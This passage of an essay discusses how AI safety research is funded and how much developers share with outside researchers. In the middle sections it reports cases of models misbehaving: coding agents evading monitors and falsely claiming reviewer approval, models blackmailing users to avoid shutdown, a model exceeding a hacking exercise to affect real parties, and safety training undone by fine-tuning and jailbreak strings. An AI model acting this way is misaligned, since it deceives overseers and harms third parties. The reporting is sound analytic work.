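The NSF's approach was the closest to Bush's. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals on a broad subject, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and researchers wrote their own questions. The NSF relies on peer review by other specialists. In an award abstract that GrantEngine reproduces, the foundation cites its two usual criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts (the likely benefit to society). Neither criterion requires the result to be useful to a particular company or regulator.

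Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF SLES programme. ExecutiveGov reported that the first awards went to 11 projects, at about $1 million each. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania won one for "Bridging offline design and online adaptation" (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). The problem is how to keep a system safe when it keeps adjusting to its surroundings after its designers have finished. Another grant pays for tests on small driverless cars.

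Several of these projects come from control engineering, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft stable. The field has its own standards of proof, so peer reviewers can judge its proposals with confidence. They may find it harder to judge a proposal about deception in a language model, because specialists disagree about what would count as evidence. Peer review gives scientists freedom, but it probably favours fields that already have methods. The NSF has since archived the call.

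### A set problem and open methods: the Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and asked researchers in any discipline to propose their own methods for working on two problems. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes these as how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

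AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability, and "actionability", roughly whether anyone could act on the result. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and gave each team a "research sponsor", who worked with it for four weeks on its plan, budget and account of how the research would make a difference. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. At most 7.5% of applicants got a grant, but more than half of those on the shortlist did, so most of the selection happened in the brief first stage.

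Bush would have objected to the actionability test because it judges likely usefulness, which he said nobody could foresee. He would also have objected that the sponsor helps to shape the research before the grant and can stay involved afterwards, because he wanted institutions to control the method and scope of their own work. But an applicant from economics may not know which problems in alignment are real, and a month with a specialist is a quick way to find out.

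AISI's criteria left room for speculative research. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. They are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce good models, but nobody can predict which of many possible models they will produce.

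Silverstein is a theoretical physicist known for work on string theory and the early universe. She and Bruno De Luca published the method in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (2022), before the Alignment Project existed. The method treats training as the motion of a particle that conserves energy, and uses equations from physics to predict where the particle is likely to end up. The grant will fund tests at a larger scale and research into whether the method can steer training away from misaligned models. The case fits Bush's argument because an idea from physics unexpectedly became relevant to safety, and it fits Stokes's because a funder with a practical problem is paying to find out whether the idea helps.

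About £27 million was available, an average of £450,000 a project, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed, and a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the advisory board. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that the hardest problems needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

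This arrangement brings in money and people who know the newest models, but it could also discourage research that would embarrass the companies. None of the government's accounts describes a developer choosing or blocking a project, and the two set problems are uncomfortable for the industry. A subtler risk is that a fund will neglect questions that don't interest its donors, such as whether companies report their own test results fairly.

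Truman's 1947 complaint, that people from institutions eligible for grants would control the money, also has a modern counterpart. The third project AISI describes belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system that explains and checks claims without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals, and AISI did not say in its announcement whether he took part in the decision. In a small field, the people best able to judge applications often have ties to possible recipients.

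The project has fallen short of Bush's principle that funding should be stable. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who changed fields because of the first round would have good reason to worry.

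### A director's bet: Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, gives far more power to individuals. It appoints a programme director, who writes a "thesis" about what might be possible and then pays teams to pursue it. One of ARIA's criteria for a programme is that the result would be unlikely without its help. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists £59 million for Safeguarded AI.

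The first director, David Dalrymple, published his thesis in early 2024. He wanted AI systems to act in the world only through a "gatekeeper". Researchers would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and state precisely what must not happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the risk would stay below an agreed limit. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a small, trusted program could check it. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would try them in industry.

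Dalrymple cancelled the main competition for the AI-training part in late 2025, just before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He expected general-purpose models to soon have most of the skills he had planned to pay for, and thought it more likely than not that he would choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed to stop during a call.

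Dalrymple has since become an adviser. His successor, Ammann, set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million meant for training AI went to the tools. She also judged that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient. It is starting with software that AI agents can prove free of certain security flaws.

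These events support both sides. A director who was free to choose the questions made forecasts that failed within two years, as Bush would have expected. But the director could also abandon the plan after a few conversations, whereas a peer-reviewed programme might have kept funding work that the companies were about to do themselves. The sudden change did hurt teams that had nearly finished their applications.

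A programme with a firm practical goal can also fund very abstract research. Many of this programme's grants are in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Two of the funded mathematicians, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published *Compositionality of Lyapunov Functions via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* in April 2026. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that can show that a system will settle down rather than run out of control. The paper is about building such guarantees for a large system from guarantees about its parts. This would help with systems too big to analyse whole, such as a power grid, though it isn't yet used to protect one. Ammann lists the paper among the works that support the programme's thinking.

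### Political appointees and grant selection

In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, proposed regulations that would require a senior political appointee to approve every discretionary federal award, meaning any grant whose recipient the agency chooses (Cobb 2026, in *Washington Update*). Awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" (quoted in Research!America 2026). Peer review would continue, but only as advice, and appointees could not routinely defer to it. The regulations would also make it easier to cancel a grant that no longer fitted those priorities.

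OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) justifies the changes as improving transparency and accountability and preventing waste. Kratsios gave a scientific reason at the House hearing in July. Kovac reported that he said fewer grants were going to groundbreaking or unusual ideas, and that he promised NSF awards would still depend on merit. Peer reviewers can be cautious, as many scientists complain. But appointees who must show that each grant serves the President's priorities also have little reason to take chances on unusual ideas.

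The rule would be bad for Bush's model, whatever its effect on safety. Stokes and Sarewitz wanted public needs to influence the choice of problem, and an elected government has a fair claim to decide what those needs are, but a much weaker claim to choose between two proofs or two experiments. The present White House has endorsed research on interpretability and robustness, so its appointees might readily approve such grants. Another administration might see them as an obstacle to American companies, and a four-year project could begin under one administration and end under the other.

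Congress has paused the rule until 11 December. The House passed the temporary funding bill containing the pause by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. *The Year-End Pile-Up*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which opposes the rule, reported on 7 December that talks on a new funding bill were under way and some members of both parties supported an extension. Without an extension, OMB could publish a final rule once it has dealt with nearly 500,000 public comments. The rule generally could not take effect for at least 30 days after publication, and a legal challenge is likely.

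In November, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the NSF and the Education Department had already proposed similar rules of their own (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). The NSF has since dropped some of the most similar provisions, according to *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026).

### Copying the wartime Bush

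Some people who want more direction in AI safety research cite what Bush himself did in 1940, before he proposed the 1945 model. *Industrializing a small field*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, points out that he went to Roosevelt for authority and money. Then, instead of waiting for applications, he recruited a handful of senior figures, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, who drew other scientists into work on set problems. The post urges safety funders to do the same by deciding what the field needs, finding the people whose work is closest to it, and asking what it would take for them to switch.

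Its main example is verification, which here means checking whether a company or country is keeping an agreement about AI. Researchers in that area have borrowed a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, in which opponents will cheat unless they are likely enough to get caught. The post reports no public sign that any safety funder has offered Aumann and Lindell money to continue. It notes that the Alignment Project funds several cryptographers, but finds only one of those grants explicitly for verification.

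Funders could have approached Aumann or Lindell privately, so this is weak evidence about what funders do. The advice is still sensible, and Myers's findings partly support it, since scientists who will not change subject for an ordinary grant may do so for a large one. But money alone may not be enough. Bush's recruits had a war to win, many of their universities had turned over whole laboratories to the war effort, and the armed forces were waiting to use the results.

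In his 1945 report, Bush wrote that the country must "remove the rigid controls which we have had to impose" during the war and recover freedom of inquiry. He thought the war had used up knowledge that only free research could replace.

The wartime method works when people already know roughly what to build. The physicists Bush's organisation recruited already knew about fission, and the radar engineers had a British device that produced powerful short radio waves. Some parts of AI safety, including verification and tamper-resistant safeguards, are similar, because a funder can describe the problem and name people with the right skills. Researchers do not agree on what a solution would look like for aligning systems much more capable than people, so a recruiter would struggle to know whom to ask. Open calls like the Alignment Project's make more sense there, provided they last long enough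 for newcomers to learn the subject.

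## What becomes public knowledge, and what developers hold back

Bush assumed that university scientists could study nature without permission and would publish what they found. Neither assumption holds for the most capable AI models. These models run on computers their developers control, so developers decide who may examine them, how closely, and sometimes what the examiners may publish. Beyond what some disclosure laws require, developers also choose how much of their own safety research to share.

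### What a researcher can learn from each kind of access

Most outsiders can only send a model questions and read its answers, either in a chat window or through a programming interface that lets them send thousands. This is enough to measure how often a model flatters users or refuses harmless requests, and how often jailbreaks work. But outsiders can't learn from answers alone why a model behaves as it does, or rule out behaviour that appears only under conditions nobody has tried. The developer may also replace the model or add a filter without telling anyone. If a jailbreak that worked in March fails in June, an outsider can't tell whether the model has improved or a filter now blocks the request.

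Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some developers sell it as a service that lets customers upload examples and use the altered model without seeing its parameters. Safety researchers can use the service to test how easily someone could undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction, with only ten harmful examples and at a cost of less than $0.20.

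Betley, Tan and colleagues got a stranger result from fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI, yet on a set of selected questions the altered model gave alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class, the effect disappeared.

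Outsiders discovered the effect through a commercial service, but explaining it required looking at the model's internals, meaning its parameters and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. OpenAI's staff could do that with GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active in the altered models. One of them, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, largely controlled the bad behaviour. Outsiders could not inspect GPT-4o's internals, and could study the effect further only because similar models were free to download. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in these open-weight models, one of them with only half a billion parameters.

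Access to internals also allows stronger attacks. Someone with the parameters can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the model's chance of complying. Zou, Wang and colleagues used this method on open-weight models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), then tried the resulting strings of characters on closed models. The strings worked more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 but about 2% of the time against Claude 2. Attacks developed on an open model can therefore reveal weaknesses in a closed one, but a closed model that resists them may still have a similar weakness that a direct attack would find.

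Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to the model's internals and to information from outside it, such as how the developer trained and tested it. Records of actual use belong on that list, because a laboratory test can show that an agent is capable of misbehaving but not how often it does so in use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. It found severe cases of evading a monitor and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents had falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

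Developers hold far more of these records than anyone else, including universities. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training, and had a model review the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out.

### Computing power, and how far open-weight models help

Universities are also short of computing power. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth could use Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip. The survey was small and is now two years old. Some researchers have since gained access to much more computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448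 Nvidia chips. However, researchers in every subject share it, and in the same year one developer, xAI, was running a cluster of about 200,000 chips.

Safety research rarely needs a whole cluster of that size, because most of it examines existing models instead of training new ones. But even a model that anyone can download may be too big for most laboratories to run. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, so storing them requires thirteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Processing text requires additional memory, and fine-tuning the whole model requires several times as much as storing it.

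One remedy is shared facilities such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, for which the NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million. It keeps large open-weight models running and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and alter their internals remotely. It is a cheap modern example of the shared facilities Bush wanted government to support. AISI also offers some grant holders computing power and credits for commercial models, support it describes as "beyond typical academic reach".

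Open-weight models can substitute for closed ones partly because they are months behind rather than years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model trailed the best publicly available closed model by about three months. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that open models saw questions similar to the public ones in training, which raised their scores.

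A lag of a few months may also represent more progress than it used to. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when it includes all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At those rates, three months of progress would previously have taken about four to six months. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that developers use internally but have not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses one such model, identified only as "Model 2".

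For research into how language models work in general, a lag of a few months hardly matters. Emergent misalignment, for example, appears in models that were already old when researchers studied it. But researchers can't use open-weight models to answer questions about a particular developer's product, such as whether Claude behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether OpenAI's monitoring catches an agent that misbehaves. The most capable open models also come from Chinese companies with their own training methods, so a finding about one may not apply to an American model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows the difference in practice, since METR evaluated DeepSeek's and Qwen's open models without company involvement but worked with the developers to evaluate Claude and GPT models.

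### On whose terms

An ordinary researcher uses a developer's model as a customer, bound by the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that terms written to stop misuse also forbid much of what a safety tester does, such as trying to get a model to produce dangerous material. A developer can suspend the account of a tester who breaks these terms. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith. Several developers give researchers free credits, but they choose who receives them.

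The most dangerous abilities are harder still to study from outside. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and so planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. This is reasonable because a hacker could use the same access, but it also means that OpenAI picks the people who will check its judgement.

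AISI gets much closer. It tells recruits that its staff have priority access to leading models, and it can test them without the usual safeguards. In one evaluation, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the filters against cyberattacks switched off and an internet connection left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August 2026, and in October Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside another report by the institute. AISI can evidently publish results that embarrass both a developer and itself, since its own test had caused the incident. But in a 2024 account of its approach to evaluations, the institute said it would release only a selection of results and restrict proprietary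 and security-sensitive information.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary, even between one evaluator and one company within a few weeks. For a review published on 20 October 2026, METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that this was the older arrangement.

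Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving a METR team access close to that of an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto but may still require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Sizov (2026), a journalist who quotes the announcement. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. However, a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

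METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models for the work. Donors in effect pay for its independence, and METR's *Updates* (2026) reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But very few people get access this deep, and they have to keep secrets even from their colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

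### Four reasons to withhold a finding

A developer may keep a safety finding to itself because rivals could use it. This is Nelson's and Arrow's appropriability problem again, and it is greater in AI because safety methods overlap heavily with methods for building better models. If a company describes how it trained a model to be honest, it will also reveal much about how it trains models in general.

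Legal risk gives companies another reason to hold back research. A study showing that a product may harm people can help someone who later sues, especially if the company did not act on the findings. The clearest allegations come from outside AI safety. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate committee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on the harm its virtual-reality products might do to children. Meta rejected the accusation and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. AI developers also face lawsuits, so they have the same incentive, whether or not they act on it.

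Developers may hold back embarrassing findings even when publishing them carries no legal risk. For example, a company that has advertised its model as safe would prefer not to publish a paper showing that a competitor's is safer. Other findings would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable jailbreak or a list of the biological tasks at which a model is most helpful.

Companies often give several of these reasons together. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size, training data and method. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but what it withholds is some evidence of them. A company that fears misuse has reason to publish its conclusions about risk and withhold the method, while one that fears embarrassment will withhold the conclusions too. A company that fears competition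 is more like the first, because rivals want methods and data rather than conclusions about risk.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fits the competitive explanation. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on computing, staff and model performance. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

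The motive in that sentence is both competitive and about safety, since Anthropic believes the whole industry is moving too fast. The public still lost important information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR did print a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

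### How much goes unpublished

Outsiders can't count the research that AI companies keep private, so researchers have counted published papers instead. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine kinds of work and found few or none on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, on systems designed to be safe from the start, or on models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic, for example, has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models.

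*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger count. It selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and compared five companies with six American universities. The companies increasingly wrote about aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to what happens afterwards. The paper found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, persuasion and addictive features. Companies hold the best records on these subjects and might find the results awkward.

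Neither study can distinguish research that a company suppressed from research it never did. A large number of published safety papers can also make a company look more open than it is. Suppose a company runs 100 safety studies and 30 of them find a serious problem. If it publishes 90% of the reassuring studies and 30% of the worrying ones, readers will see 63 reassuring papers and nine worrying ones. Serious problems will then appear in 12.5% of the published papers, compared with 30% of all the studies.

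Two news reports from 2025 describe roughly this kind of selection. In April, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Their sources were current and former research scientists, some of whom said it would be hard to publish a paper showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. They also said the company had blocked a paper exposing a weakness in ChatGPT because OpenAI might see it as an attack. Google DeepMind replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

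In December, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that OpenAI had grown reluctant to release research on AI's possible harm to the economy. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that their team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI said the team did rigorous work and studied disruption as well as benefits. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish papers about them. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but Bush expected universities to publish whether or not they had a solution.

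Both reports depend mainly on unnamed insiders, who may have had grievances and could each see only part of the company. The reports are still better evidence about suppression than a count of papers, because they describe decisions that leave no public trace. A possible third case concerns an incident rather than a study. Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to cooperate on tasks, and that OpenAI seemed to have known this for many months without disclosing it.

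METR's reviews are the strongest evidence because its staff have read both the public and the private version of the same document. The October review concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A university researcher who relied on the published report would therefore have overestimated one of Anthropic's main defences.

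The estimates of research speed also differed, though less. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but readers might reasonably have taken it to mean a figure well below two.

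Two differences at one company don't show that the whole industry hides bad news. Anthropic also exposed itself to this criticism by letting METR compare the versions, which a more secretive developer would not have allowed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the public text left out nothing important to its conclusions.

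### What developers do publish

Developers publish a great deal that Bush would have recognised as scientific capital. With each major model they usually release a system card, a long document that describes the tests they ran and the faults they found. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). The company released its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with two critical reviews, one by METR and one by other Anthropic staff. METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises what the company removed from the public version.

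Companies also publish unflattering experiments on their own models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study with co-authors from Anthropic and AISI, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The year before, they reported that models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude, would blackmail a user in some test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

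In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and posted the results, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes. OpenAI examined two Claude models, and Anthropic examined four of OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Testing by a rival is a useful check because the rival has expertise and no wish to flatter. But these tests covered only released models, and antitrust law complicates closer cooperation.

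Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find incidents it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and disclosed three. While gathering records for METR, its staff noticed a set of transcripts missing from that search, which contained a fourth break-in from January 2026. Anthropic told the affected parties and then began the larger search of 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

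Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that published accounts of AI safety methods still leave out the details other people most need. She says that researchers at AI companies learn about each other's methods mainly from public papers and reports, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. These documents seldom include enough detail for another company to copy the method and test it on its own models. If she is right, secrecy about methods holds back other developers' safety work as well as university research. She also wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can judge the evaluators, since a company could otherwise hire a friendly one without anyone knowing.

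Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR did not release the prompts or code behind its investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Her standard is that a careful reader should be able to form an independent view from the published evidence. METR's November report on Anthropic only partly met that standard, and the shortfall was not METR's choice.

### The cryptography findings and Bush's release board

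On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found these while testing what unreleased models could do. The companies named no algorithms in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

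The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a company can't repair them with a software update, and everyone who relies on the affected systems has to move to different ones. The companies say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Until enough other organisations have done the same, a published method would help attackers more than defenders.

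Anthropic's conduct in July supports this explanation. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes two other attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic published these harmless findings but held back the dangerous ones from December, although those were probably the more impressive advertisement for its models.

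Publication in July also let other people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because the finders can share the code and let anyone watch it recover a secret key. Few people can check the December findings, so everyone else has to trust officials and the two companies. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the findings were new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

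Official warnings did not make the risk easy to judge. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A bank deciding how quickly to replace its systems would want to know which algorithms are weak and how weak they are.

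The board Bush proposed would have faced similar choices about wartime science, and he wanted it to release findings as soon as the enemy could no longer use them in the war. He also thought the government could usually publish the underlying science without revealing the particular weapons and devices that used it. AI developers could often follow the same rule. For example, they could publish how they measure whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, but keep the most dangerous questions and answers secret.

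The rule works less well for the cryptographic findings, because anyone who understands the mathematical weakness well enough can start writing the attack. Bush's point about rediscovery still applies, however. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and they cite Shafi Goldwasser, one of the cryptographers behind the work on undetectable backdoors, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. Secrecy therefore only delays discovery. The delay is useful if defenders can replace the weak systems before somebody else finds the flaw, but secrecy does harm if it leaves them unaware of how urgent the work is.

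In software security, people who find a flaw commonly give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer, but a distant date can still be useful. The joint statement gives no date or condition for publishing the methods.

The other difference from Bush's plan is who decides. His board would have given half the votes to scientists, who had professional reasons to want results published, and the knowledge under review already belonged largely to the government. In December, the companies and government officials made the decision themselves. Independent cryptographers had no formal vote, and neither did foreign governments whose citizens use the same systems. A modern board could give both groups a vote, but it could rule only on findings it knew about, and at present it would depend on the developers to report them.

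## How companies take up published research, and which safety results they have used

Once a finding is public, a company still has to notice it, understand it and see a reason to use it. Bush expected commercial incentives to lead companies to do all three. In much of industry they do, and economists have learned a good deal about how this happens.

### Papers, people, patents and start-ups

Reading published research is the cheapest way for a company to get outside knowledge. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A year later OpenAI released the first GPT model, which used that design, although none of the transformer's inventors had joined the company.

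Companies also hire the people who did the research, license universities' patents and buy start-ups that researchers have founded. In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They formed a company with no products, and Google bought it in 2013, reportedly for $44 million, mainly to hire the three of them. Canadian public grants had supported Hinton's work on neural networks through years when few companies were interested, so this is close to what Bush had in mind.

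Patents became a more important route after 1980, when the Bayh-Dole Act let American universities own inventions they made with federal money. University patents rose about twenty-five-fold between 1981 and 2016, from a small base, while university papers rose by about 75% (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023, *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*).

All these routes require a company to understand what it is getting. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and "apply it to commercial ends". They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Just as students who have learned one programming language pick up another more easily, a company that does its own research is better at using other people's. This is another answer to Nelson's question of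 why some companies pay for basic research when rivals can copy it.

A company's organisation also affects how well it uses outside research. Many firms rely on a few "gatekeepers", who follow that research and explain it to their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal thought this worked badly when a field was changing fast, because nobody could tell in advance which part of the company would need a given finding. They also warned that a team whose members share the same specialised language may stop listening to outsiders, and that a firm that neglects a subject early on may later fail to see why it matters.

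Large American companies once had big laboratories, such as Bell Labs, that could turn academic science into products. Many of those laboratories have shrunk or closed. Universities now do most of the basic research, start-ups look for uses, and large firms develop what works. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues suggest in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (2025) that this division of labour has helped in some sectors and left a gap in others.

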